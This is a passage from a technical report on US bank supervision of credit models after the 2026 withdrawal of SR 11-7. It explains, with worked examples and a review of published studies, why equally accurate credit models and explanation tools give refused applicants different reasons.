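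Examiners could more realistically act on a breach of law, because the duty to give reasons comes from Regulation B, not from guidance. The OCC has also proposed a limit here. Forvis Mazars reports that under the proposal, still open for comment at the end of August, examiners could make a violation a matter requiring attention only if it was "substantive". A violation could qualify by being systemic or by causing more than minimal harm to customers. A fault in explanation software would probably be systemic, since the same code produces every letter. But the examiner would first have to establish a violation, and a change in reasons is not enough to show one, since the old and new reasons can both be accurate.

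### What the agencies withdrew

The April package removed more than SR 11-7. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC between them rescinded:

- the 2011 guidance itself (SR 11-7 and OCC Bulletin 2011-12) and the FDIC's 2017 letter adopting it (FIL-22-2017)
- the 2021 statement on models that banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law (SR 21-8 and OCC Bulletin 2021-19), along with a 2021 FDIC letter on model risk (FIL-27-2021)
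- the OCC's "Model Risk Management" handbook booklet of 2021
- OCC Bulletin 1997-24, "Credit Scoring Models: Examination Guidance", with its appendix on safety, soundness and compliance.

The booklet and the 1997 bulletin matter most for credit explanations. The booklet defined explainability and applied it to credit underwriting. The bulletin gave guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The OCC said only that the bulletin was older than the 2011 guidance and discussed credit score modelling practices. SR 26-2 does not define explainability or mention credit scoring, so national banks lost both texts without a direct substitute.

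### Examiner guidance since April

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, announced a framework to help the agency's examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. Following a September executive order, the agency now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence". It lists credit decisioning first among the uses covered, which might suggest that the framework fills the gap.

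The OCC's framework is only partly relevant to most credit models. The OCC states in the first footnote that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is therefore "more applicable to generative and agentic SI". A boosted-tree model that estimates default stays under SR 26-2. The footnote's wording does not forbid an examiner from applying an idea from the framework to such a model, but the framework was written mainly for other systems.

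The OCC's framework for bank use of super intelligence has ideas worth borrowing for credit models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC lists explainability among the factors a bank could use to classify the risk of an AI system. The OCC also acknowledges that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, and suggests adapting model risk management to systems that update continuously or give different outputs for the same input. Retrained credit models raise a milder version of the first problem, and sampled SHAP values raise a milder version of the second.

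The two texts also differ on complexity. Under SR 26-2, complexity raises a model's inherent risk. In the November framework, the OCC suggests classifying risk by the consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and how much authority the bank has handed over, instead of by technical sophistication. Under that approach, a simple scorecard used to reject applicants automatically could deserve closer attention than a neural network used only to advise a loan officer.

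The framework creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster. It may still affect banks more than that implies. Schroeder (2026) notes in the Reuters report *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks usually comply closely with such documents even though they are not binding.

State supervisors acted first. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, their national association, released a framework to help state examiners assess AI, according to its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. The framework covers state-chartered banks and the non-bank financial companies that states license. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and puts the states' share of US banks at about 79 per cent. PYMNTS's *State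 Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reports that the framework also covers generative AI. Many state-chartered banks are far below $30 billion in assets, so the framework applies to lenders that the federal agencies largely left out in April.

In April the OCC said that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI "in the near future". It is unclear whether they have done so. The mid-September PYMNTS headline about a "federal gap" is weak evidence either way, because a request for information would not have closed that gap. A new request could usefully combine two questions from the 2021 request, on reasons for refusing credit and on models that update themselves.

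### Flexibility or lost grounds for challenge

Sullivan & Cromwell argue that the revision gives banks considerable discretion, should reduce the burden of compliance, and lets them concentrate on the models that matter. It may also support banks that had already tailored their programmes to their own risks. Another argument for the revision is that it does not prescribe an explanation method. Practitioners have no settled way to choose between SHAP and LIME when the two disagree, so prescribing one in April might have fixed a poor test in place for another fifteen years.

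Others think examiners can manage without detailed rules. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. That may be right about their powers, but it helps less with unstable explanations, because no supervisor had asked banks to compare reasons before and after retraining, even under the earlier, longer guidance.

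Published criticism has mostly concerned wider policy. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks made worse by AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. Neither complaint addresses the reasons given to refused applicants.

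Comparing the two texts supports a narrower objection, that validators now have less to cite in arguments inside the bank. Suppose a validator wants to delay a retrained model until someone has compared its refusal reasons with the old ones. In 2025 the validator could have cited the documentation standard, sensitivity analysis and the clause on models that fail to outperform their predecessors. The developer could have disputed how each one applied, but would have had to answer them. Today the developer can reply that the text only calls for "adequate" documentation, that interpretability measures "may be more practical" for some models, and that ignoring either brings no criticism.

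How much this matters depends on the bank's policy. SR 26-2 does not stop a bank from keeping its older requirements, and Sullivan & Cromwell advise clients to maintain appropriate protections against model risk. If the bank has kept the older requirements, a validator can still insist on the comparison. If it has cut its policy to match the new guidance, the validator would have to persuade the developers that the comparison is worth the delay.

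## Why do equally accurate models give different explanations?

Equally accurate models can give different explanations because attributions depend on how a model divides its weight among the features, and many divisions lead to nearly the same predictions. A validator who wants to delay a retrained model until someone has compared the reasons it gives with those from before retraining needs to explain this.

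### The Rashomon set

In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) considered choosing the best five of 30 predictors for a linear regression, which allows about 140,000 combinations. He gave three example equations whose errors were within 1 per cent of each other. No variable appears in all three, and only one appears in two. Breiman named this the Rashomon Effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes from this that analysts could not tell which model had generated their data.

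Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the idea a formal definition. Take a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a measure of error $L$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The **Rashomon set** is

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z)\le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z)+\epsilon\}$$

where $Z$ is a randomly drawn borrower's features and outcome, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all borrowers. In practice an analyst averages over a sample instead. The reference can be the model a bank already uses or the best one it has found.

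The analyst also chooses the tolerance. Suppose a bank measures error as one minus the AUC and uses the scorecard with tree-chosen bands as its reference. The scorecard with hand-chosen bands then falls within a tolerance of 0.002 but not 0.001.

### Two features that can replace each other

Suppose a lender uses two standardised features, card utilisation $x_1$ and card balance $x_2$. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. Two models score risk as

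$$A=0.6x_1+0.1x_2,\qquad B=0.1x_1+0.6x_2$$

An applicant is two standard deviations above average on both features. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) shows that the Shapley value of a feature in such a model is its coefficient times the applicant's value for that feature.

| Model | Utilisation | Balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
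| A | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The score is the same, but the top reason changes from utilisation to balance.

The two models score most other applicants alike too. Their scores differ by $0.5(x_1-x_2)$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=0.25\times 2(1-0.95)=0.025$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(A)=\operatorname{Var}(B)=0.36+0.01+2(0.6)(0.1)(0.95)=0.484$$

The difference between the two scores therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.16, compared with about 0.70 for either score. Each feature's attribution changes by half the feature's value, so the change has a standard deviation of 0.5. The two changes go in opposite directions and nearly cancel in the score, because utilisation and balance usually rise and fall together. If the features follow a joint normal distribution, the two models give the larger attribution to different features for about 93 per cent of applicants.

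Suppose the least-squares model is $0.35x_1+0.35x_2$. Models A and B each differ from it by $0.25(x_1-x_2)$, which adds only 0.00625 to the mean squared error. If the features were uncorrelated, the same coefficients would add 0.125, twenty times as much, and the data would be far more likely to rule out both models.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) note in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* that the Rashomon set of linear models, meaning those with nearly the lowest error, is an ellipsoid around the least-squares solution. With two standardised features of correlation $\rho$, each coefficient can move by up to $\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\rho^2)}$ in either direction, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed increase in mean squared error. At a correlation of 0.95, that range is 3.2 times as wide as with no correlation. If the range includes zero, a feature can count against an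 applicant in one model and in their favour in another.

### How training picks one model

Correlations this high do occur in credit data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports correlations of up to 0.95 among monthly bill amounts in a Taiwanese credit-card dataset. But for the order of two correlated features to be unstable, they also need to be of similar importance. In the paper's Lending Club data, borrowers' age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, yet their order stayed stable when the model was retrained, because age contributed about three times as much.

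Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can match every model, stay the same when the model is retrained and order every pair of features. If one model ranks utilisation first and another ranks balance first, any fixed order contradicts one of them. The theorem assumes that training can produce both models, so its practical importance depends on how often that happens.

With boosted trees, a small chance difference can decide which of two similar features the first tree splits on. In the Caraker analysis, that split uses up most of the information the two features share, leaving a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the other feature's variance, or about 10 per cent at a correlation of 0.95. The theory then predicts about ten times as many splits on the first feature as on the other, but in the researchers' own simulations the ratio was only about two, both for trees with a single split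 and for trees six levels deep. Random forests train their trees independently, so these chance differences tend to average out.

**The random seed** affects boosted trees only if training involves random choices, such as sampling rows or columns. When Caraker and colleagues turned sampling off in XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, 50 models with different seeds gave identical rankings. The seed usually affects neural networks because they start from random weights and process the data in random order. Breiman trained a small network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

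In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested these sources of randomness separately. They trained sets of 100 networks, varying only one source in each set: the starting weights, the order of the data, or dropout, which temporarily switches off parts of the network during training. On three tabular datasets, none of them about credit, the networks' most important features generally overlapped least when the starting weights varied, even between networks that predicted the same class. Varying the starting weights also tended to produce the fewest models within a given tolerance of the best, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how much their explanations differ.

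Accuracy gives a bank little basis for choosing among models trained with different random seeds. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) covers 100 such XGBoost models of credit-card default. Their KS statistics, which measure how well a score separates defaulters from other borrowers, ranged only from 41.31 to 43.63 per cent. A bank could pick the model with the highest KS, but its small lead on one test sample may be due to chance.

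**Different training data** can have the same effect as a different seed. Breiman found that removing a random 2 to 3 per cent of the data could give a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and trained 50 models on different 80 per cent samples. They counted 45 feature pairs with unstable rankings, compared with 67 when only XGBoost's internal sampling varied. With newer data, the explanation may also change because borrowers' behaviour has changed. A bank that retrains on an extra year of records can't tell from the new explanation alone whether it reflects a change in behaviour or an arbitrary difference between models.

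Tuning choices can also determine which of several equally accurate models a developer gets. In the two-feature example, the developer might add a ridge penalty, which is based on the sum of a model's squared coefficients. The sum is 0.37 for Models A and B but only 0.245 for the evenly divided model, so the penalty favours equal attributions. A lasso penalty uses the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead. That sum is 0.7 for all three models, so the penalty doesn't favour any of them, and small quirks of the sample can determine which feature gets more of the weight.

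Brunet and colleagues used two credit datasets and one insurance dataset to compare the effect of random seeds with that of wider development choices. For each dataset, they trained 1,224 models across 408 combinations of model type and settings, and kept the best 3 per cent. They also trained 100 copies of the best combination that differed only in seed. In every comparison, the top features differed more often among the best 3 per cent than among the copies. However, the models in the best 3 per cent also had different training and validation splits, so the gap can't be attributed to model type and settings alone.

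### Borrowers who are not in the data

Models A and B agree on nearly everyone in the data, but SHAP also evaluates them on combinations of values that hardly ever occur. To find the effect of utilisation alone, SHAP keeps the applicant's utilisation at 2 and sets the balance to its average, 0. Model A scores this artificial borrower at 1.2 and model B at 0.2. The gap of 2 between utilisation and balance is more than six times its standard deviation, so the training data would contain practically no such borrower. Accuracy on real borrowers is therefore almost no evidence of which score is right.

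Flexible models make this worse because they can behave in many ways where there is no data and still fit the borrowers they were trained on. A neural network can bend in those regions, whereas a linear model has to continue in a straight line. Brunet and colleagues trained 200 small networks on artificial data with two features and kept the best 3 per cent, whose validation accuracy ranged from 93.3 to 93.6 per cent. At some points these networks gave nearly the same prediction, but their slopes, which show how the prediction would respond to each feature, pointed in very different directions.

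Apicella and colleagues cite earlier work by Semenova and others showing that noisier data also tend to enlarge the Rashomon set, the group of models that are about equally accurate. Default is a noisy outcome because a borrower with a good record may lose a job and default, while one with a poor record may repay.

### When the decision changes too

Equally accurate models can also lead to different decisions about the same person, which researchers call **predictive multiplicity**. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above 1. An applicant with utilisation of 1.6 and a balance of 1.3 scores 1.09 under model A and 0.94 under model B, so the lender refuses them only under model A. If half of all applicants score above the cut-off and the features are jointly normal, the models lead to different decisions for about 7 per cent of people, far fewer than the 93 per cent whose largest attribution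 changes.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose prediction changes under a single competing model. In data on criminal defendants, they found a competing model within 1 per cent of the baseline's error that changed the prediction for 17 per cent of people, while ambiguity was 44 per cent. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, adapted both measures to risk estimates by counting changes of at least a chosen size $\delta$. This suits credit models, where a change in the estimated probability of default can matter even if it does not cross the cut-off.

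A bank can't reliably infer how much models' explanations disagree from how much their predictions disagree, or the reverse. Brunet and colleagues measured, for each applicant, how far the models' predictions varied and how well their top five reasons agreed. In the Taiwanese card data and the insurance data, the two measures were barely correlated (−0.17 to 0.23). In Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset on serious delinquency, the correlation ranged from −0.34 to −0.58, so explanations there tended to agree less when predictions varied more. A validator who finds that retraining changed few decisions therefore learns little about whether the reasons changed.

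### What the explanation software adds

A bank that retrains a model usually computes its explanations again, which can bring in explainer randomness as well. Let $\phi(f,D)$ be an applicant's attributions from model $f$ with background data $D$, and let $f'$ and $D'$ be the new model and new background. If the background is the only thing that varies inside the explainer, the total change is

$$\phi(f',D')-\phi(f,D)=\bigl[\phi(f',D')-\phi(f,D')\bigr]+\bigl[\phi(f,D')-\phi(f,D)\bigr]$$

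The first bracket is explanation instability and the second is explainer randomness. Brunet and colleagues removed explainer randomness by reusing the same samples for every model.

**Background sampling** is most likely to change which feature ranks first when two attributions are close. With 100 random background records, the average of a standardised feature typically differs from its true value by about 0.1. Under model A, that error shifts the applicant's utilisation attribution of 1.2 by about 0.06, so utilisation still ranks well above balance, at 0.2. Under the evenly divided model, both attributions are 0.7, so a tiny difference between the background averages determines which ranks first.

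Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed explanations more than drawing new background samples did on small datasets such as German Credit, but that the reverse held on larger ones such as Give Me Some Credit. Caraker and colleagues' results on 569 medical cases fit that pattern. Retraining a neural network made 87 per cent of feature pairs unstable, while resampling 50 background records for a fixed network made 11 per cent unstable. However, they ranked features by average importance, and averaging can hide much of the noise in individual explanations.

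**Sampling of feature coalitions**, the sets of features that SHAP treats as known, adds randomness only when there are too many sets to evaluate them all. Hwang and colleagues allowed Kernel SHAP up to 1,024 sets, which covers every set for the ten features in Give Me Some Credit but not the 65,536 sets for the 16 features in German Credit. They also found that the seed setting for coalition sampling did not work, so a bank may be unable to reproduce an explanation even if it records the seed. Versions of SHAP built for trees can avoid this sampling by calculating directly from the tree structure.

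The explanation also depends on the reference population, as it did for the simulated applicant with a recent delinquency, and more computing power won't determine which group to use. If the group averages 0.2 on utilisation and −0.2 on balance, the evenly divided model attributes 0.63 to utilisation and 0.77 to balance, so balance becomes the top reason every time. Hwang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they replaced background records with a weighted set of cluster centres. The explanations varied much less between runs, but their top features often differed from those computed with the full training data.

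A bank could instead fill in a missing balance from borrowers with similar utilisation, an approach called conditional SHAP. This avoids the artificial borrower with high utilisation and an average balance. If the expected value of each feature is 0.95 times the other, model A's attributions become 0.725 for utilisation and 0.675 for balance, and model B's are reversed. The gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.05, but the top reason still changes when the bank switches models.

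## How much do explanations change in credit data?

Researchers have repeatedly retrained credit models to see how much the explanations change. Their results range from near-perfect agreement to frequent disagreement about the most important feature. The results differ partly because the researchers measured change in different ways and partly because they varied different things between models. None studied a model in use at a bank.

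### Measures of change

Let $\phi$ and $\phi'$ be the attributions that two models give the same applicant, with one number per feature.

**Distance between attribution vectors** is the overall size of the change, in the same units as the attributions:

$$D(\phi,\phi')=\sqrt{\sum_j(\phi_j-\phi'_j)^2}$$

Two explanations can be close in distance and still rank the reasons differently. Suppose a model attributes 5.0 percentage points of default risk to late payments, 3.1 to card balances, 3.0 to debt load and 2.9 to income. A second model swaps the figures for balances and income. The distance between the two explanations is only 0.28 points, but income has replaced card balances as the second reason. If the second model had instead attributed 7.0 points to late payments and matched the first on everything else, the distance would be seven times as large and the order of the reasons would be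 the same.

**Top-k Jaccard distance** compares only the sets of the $k$ largest features, $T_k$ and $T'_k$:

$$J_k=1-\frac{|T_k\cap T'_k|}{|T_k\cup T'_k|}$$

The distance is 0 when the two sets are the same and 1 when they have no feature in common, regardless of the order within each set. For the applicant with two scorecards, the two lists of three reasons share one of their five distinct features, so the distance is 0.8. With $k=3$, the distance can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

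**Rank-biased overlap** compares whole rankings and gives most weight to the top. Let $A_\ell$ be the share of features that the two rankings have in common among their first $\ell$. With $d$ features, Hwang and colleagues use

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^dA_d,\qquad p=1-\frac1d$$

An RBO of 1 means identical rankings, so researchers usually report $1-\text{RBO}$ as the disagreement. With three features, the disagreement is 0.33 if the first two swap places and 0.11 if the last two do.

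Other measures summarise many retrained models at once. The **coefficient of variation** divides the standard deviation of each feature's importance across the models, $\sigma_j$, by its mean, $\mu_j$, and averages over the $d$ features:

$$\text{CoV}=\frac1d\sum_{j}\frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}$$

A value of 0.2 means that importances typically vary by about 20 per cent of their average. Every feature counts equally, including trivial ones. A feature whose importance is 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09 in three models has a coefficient of 0.8, even though it hardly affects the score in any of them.

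**Sequential rank agreement** does the same for ranks. If $R_i(j)$ is the rank of feature $j$ in model $i$ of $L$, and $\bar R(j)$ is its average rank, then

$$\text{SRA}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\bigl(R_i(j)-\bar R(j)\bigr)^2$$

where $S$ contains every feature that reaches the top ranks, say the top ten, in at least one model. Despite the name, zero means full agreement and higher values mean less. A feature that ranks second, third and fourth in three models contributes 1. Long lists of features leave more room for ranks to move, so the values are not comparable between datasets.

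**Kendall's W** runs the other way, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. With $m$ models, $n$ features and $R_j$ as the sum of feature $j$'s ranks,

$$W=\frac{12\sum_j(R_j-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Researchers generally rank features by the absolute size of their attributions, so a feature that helped the applicant can reach the top three. On the scorecard with tree-chosen bands, having no payments 90 or more days late earns the applicant 6 points and so outranks debt load, which loses 5. The same feature ranks second on the other scorecard. When features are ranked by absolute size, the two top-three sets share two features, and the Jaccard distance falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Published figures therefore don't directly measure how much refusal letters would change, because only the features that counted against the applicant matter in those letters.

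### Neural networks for card default

*Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of the problem. The researchers, most of whom worked at the Bank of England or University College London, trained neural networks on the Taiwanese credit-card data, which cover 30,000 customers. The Bank published the study in September 2023 as Staff Working Paper 1,038, but the cover page has a warning not to report it as the Bank's view or policy.

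The researchers trained all the networks on the same 80 per cent of customers. They varied the seed, the length of training, the learning rate, the number of hidden units and the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Their grid of settings has 144 combinations. They computed attributions with DeepLIFT SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, and measured the average absolute difference in attributions between each pair of models. They then rescaled the differences so that the most similar pair scored 100 and the least similar scored 0, and did the same for predictions.

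In a regression that adjusted for differences in settings, average similarity was 52.8 for explanations and 73.9 for predictions. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the networks predict alike but explain differently. The figures are less strong support for this than they appear, because each scale runs between its own extremes, so a 53 on one and a 74 on the other could correspond to any relative amount of change. On these scales, changing the seed also reduced the similarity of predictions (by 8.3 points) more than that of explanations (by 3.9 points).

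Among the better-performing networks, the latest month's repayment status was the most important feature in 34 per cent and the least important in another 34 per cent. Sex was the most important in 9 per cent, or about 12 per cent according to the paper's later discussion. Some features raised estimated risk in one network and lowered it in another. The paper's charts show signed averages. If the ranking used them too, the "least important" feature could have the strongest effect in the opposite direction rather than a negligible effect.

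"Better-performing" meant a test accuracy above 78 per cent. But 77.88 per cent of the customers repaid, so a rule that predicted repayment for everyone would have been almost as accurate. The cut-off could have included networks that had learned very little, and there is no reason to expect explanations of such networks to identify the same variables as important. A comparison based on AUC would have been more convincing, because a model that gives everyone the same estimate scores only 0.5.

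Kumar and colleagues compared the networks with logistic regression, whose coefficients barely changed when they varied the penalty and the solver, the algorithm that finds the coefficients. This was a mild test, because logistic regression normally has a single best solution for a given penalty, which every solver should reach, and the researchers never changed the training data. The result shows that an interpretable model can remove the effect of the seed, but not that the coefficients would stay stable on a new sample of borrowers. The researchers list as weaknesses that they used only one credit dataset and one explanation method, and tested no models in actual use.

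### Boosted trees that differ only in seed

In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang used the same Taiwanese data but changed only the random seed. They trained 100 XGBoost models with identical settings, using a random 80 per cent of the features for each tree. The AUC ranged from 0.774 to 0.781, so the models were nearly equal in accuracy by a stricter standard than Kumar's. For each model, they ranked the features by their mean absolute SHAP value across customers.

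Kendall's W was 0.98 over all 79 features, which is near-perfect agreement, partly because some features apply to almost nobody. Lin and Wang had split each month's repayment status into separate yes-or-no features, such as "eight months late in April". The five lowest-ranked features each describe between 2 and 58 of the 30,000 accounts. They stay at the bottom in nearly every model, which raises W, but no applicant is likely to receive them as a reason.

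At the top, W was 0.93 for the five most important features. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. A two-month delay in the latest repayment ranked second in 93. Below that the order was less settled, as the rank counts in the preprint of *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* show:

| Feature | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
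| Credit limit | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latest repayment two months late | 4 | 93 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Latest bill | 0 | 0 | 56 | 39 | 5 |
| Latest payment amount | 0 | 0 | 29 | 49 | 22 |
| Previous payment amount | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 95 |

The credit limit and the late repayment are among the top three features in every model. The other top-three feature is the latest bill in 56 models, the latest payment amount in 29 and something else in 15. Two models picked at random from the 100 therefore have different top-three sets in at least 58 per cent of cases, always by one feature. A bank that reported only W would miss this, because W hardly changes when the third and fourth features swap places.

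The least stable features were in the middle of the ranking. The feature for using revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st, although it applied to just over half of the accounts. Lin and Wang also picked out the six features whose ranks varied most. W for these was only 0.34, which is close to a worst case and not typical of mid-ranked features. The six features' average ranks were between 24th and 37th, too low for them to be a common main reason, though a feature with little importance overall can still matter a lot for one applicant.

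Splitting repayment status into separate categories probably makes the explanations less stable. A refusal letter would more naturally cite repayment history in August than one category of it. Hwang and colleagues kept each original feature whole because a categorical feature otherwise breaks up into many indicators that are hard to interpret. Lin and Wang did not report how stable the features would be with each month's categories added back together.

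### Rare defaults and unequal costs

Defaulters are usually a small minority of borrowers, which statisticians call class imbalance. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, studied how this affects explanations, using UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020. They trained random forests and boosted trees on data with a progressively smaller share of defaults and found that SHAP and LIME explanations became less stable. They got similar results on two public credit datasets.

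Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, extended this to logistic regression and neural networks, and to cost-sensitive models, which account for the cost of each mistake. Ordinary training penalises an error on a small loan as heavily as the same error on a large one. In a cost-sensitive model, approving a borrower who defaults costs 75 per cent of the loan. Refusing one who would have repaid costs the lost profit, adjusted for what the bank could expect from lending the money to someone else.

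The researchers used four public datasets with between 1,000 and 112,915 borrowers and original default rates from 6.7 to 30 per cent. They set aside 300 borrowers from each dataset whose predictions they would explain. They resampled the rest to eight default rates between 1 and 30 per cent and drew 25 samples at each rate. On each sample they trained four types of model in ordinary and cost-sensitive versions, for a total of 6,400 models. They computed SHAP and LIME importances for every model and measured how much the importances varied across the 25 samples.

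Cost-sensitive models had higher coefficients of variation at every default rate and in all four datasets, for both SHAP and LIME. Explanations also became less stable as defaults became rarer, most sharply below a default rate of about 5 per cent, and this effect was stronger for the cost-sensitive models. Ballegeer and colleagues suspect that building costs into training makes the relationship between features and default noisier. The results for ranks were similar but less regular. In two datasets, SHAP's rank agreement did not steadily worsen as defaults became rarer.

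The two kinds of model differ in accuracy. Averaged over the datasets, ordinary boosted trees had an AUC of 0.837 and a Brier score of 0.102, compared with 0.803 and 0.202 for the cost-sensitive version. But the cost-sensitive trees did much better on expected cost, so a bank that switched to them would be changing its goal as well as its explanations. Within each kind, the 25 models differ only in their training sample, so comparing them is closer to what happens when a bank retrains.

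The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a low default rate from the effect of having few defaulters. To keep sample size out of the comparison, the researchers gave all the resampled training sets in a dataset the same number of borrowers, so lowering the default rate also reduced the number of defaulters. At a 1 per cent rate, a training set has about 250 defaulters in Give Me Some Credit, the largest dataset, and fewer than a dozen in the smallest. Any model trained on so few defaulters would probably give unstable explanations. A large lender with the same default rate may have tens of thousands of defaulters in its records, and the experiment doesn't show how stable its model's explanations would be.

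Contrary to the general pattern, explanations in the Give Me Some Credit dataset also became less stable when the researchers raised the default rate from 6.7 per cent to 25 per cent or more. Rebalancing data in this way is a common method of helping a model learn about defaulters.

The researchers refitted the explainers on each new training set, so their figures reflect some randomness in the explainers, particularly LIME, as well as instability in the explanations. Even so, LIME's coefficients of variation were generally lower than SHAP's. This does not make LIME more accurate, since an explanation can be stable because it is crude.

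### Retraining and explainer randomness measured separately

Hwang and colleagues separated the two sources by using one seed for training the model, including the choice of its settings, and another for SHAP's background sample. They varied each seed in turn across five runs, holding the other fixed, and compared all ten pairs of those runs for every applicant. Their credit datasets were German Credit, with 988 records, and a version of Give Me Some Credit with 45,000.

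Their percentages for credit data all come from the second half of the design, in which the model stayed fixed. For a neural network built for tabular data and 100 random background records, Hwang and colleagues found:

| Share of pairs of runs that differ | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Most important feature | 4.4% | 42.9% |
| Set of the top three features | 28% | 49% |

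In the Give Me Some Credit data, the most important feature changed at least once in five runs for 67.7 per cent of applicants. A method that picks more representative background records reduced disagreement between pairs of runs from 42.9 to 32.0 per cent. Using 1,600 background records instead of 100 cut changes in the top three features from 49 to 19 per cent, but neither step makes the explanation unique.

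Confident predictions did not always have stable explanations either. Explanations generally varied more for applicants near the middle of the probability scale. In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, several types of model gave more variable explanations for applicants whose estimated probability was below 10 or above 90 per cent. Hwang and colleagues think this may be because these applicants' attributions are small and close together, so a slight change can reorder them.

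Alice, the rejected German Credit applicant whose two explanations shared no top-three feature, is an extreme case. None of her features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs, while the median applicant in that dataset had three that did. Her case shows that explanations can vary this much even when the model rejects someone with 94 per cent confidence, but most applicants in German Credit would see much the same reasons each time.

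The distance between attribution vectors detected almost none of this. The researchers counted a distance as large only if it exceeded what they would expect from attributions divided up at random, and the share of pairs above that threshold rounded to zero in every dataset. The threshold was high. For Give Me Some Credit, where the average default rate is 6.7 per cent, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points of default probability. Most applicants' attributions are too small to differ by that much. The zero therefore reflects the choice of threshold as well as the weakness of distance as a measure.

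For top-three sets, by contrast, the threshold was lower than the smallest possible change, so replacing a single feature counted as a change. The 49 per cent is the share of pairs whose top-three sets differed, including pairs where the third and fourth features swapped places.

Hwang and colleagues reported the effect of retraining only in charts and text. Retraining generally affected explanations more than the background sample did in German Credit, which had 790 training records, and less in Give Me Some Credit, which had 36,000, probably because a model trained on more data varies less. The faulty coalition seed also kept the researchers from fully separating the sources of variation. The result suggests that a lender with plenty of data should check its explainer before attributing unstable explanations to the model, but it does not show how often retraining alone would change the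 reasons given to an applicant.

### Comparisons of explanation tools

The research organisation FinRegLab worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford on a larger evaluation of the software that lenders can buy. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), an update of a 2022 version, covers tools from seven companies, including H2O.ai, Fiddler and Zest AI, along with several open-source ones. The team built a range of underwriting models and applied the tools to them.

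FinRegLab's evaluation examined fidelity, or how well an explanation reflects what the model does, and consistency, which mainly meant whether different tools gave the same information for the same question about the same model. This is closer to measuring disagreement between SHAP and LIME than to measuring explanation instability. Tools could agree with one another on this year's model and on next year's, even if the reasons they gave changed completely between the two.

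*A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring*, a KU Leuven paper by Sepúlveda, Baesens and Verdonck, may offer a more direct comparison. It proposes testing the stability of SHAP alongside accuracy, using sequential rank agreement, the coefficient of variation and a third measure for individual explanations. The abstract reports that predictive performance alone is not enough to judge a model's reliability, but gives no figures.

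### Where the results conflict

The four studies that describe their retraining in most detail did not change the same things.

| Study | What changed between models | Did the explainer change too? | Most important feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Seed, training length, learning rate, network size, optimiser | Not tested separately | The same one in 34% of networks |
| Lin and Wang | Seed | Probably not, with SHAP for trees | The same one in 96% of models |
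| Ballegeer and colleagues | Sample of borrowers and default rate | Yes, refitted each time | No figure for single features |
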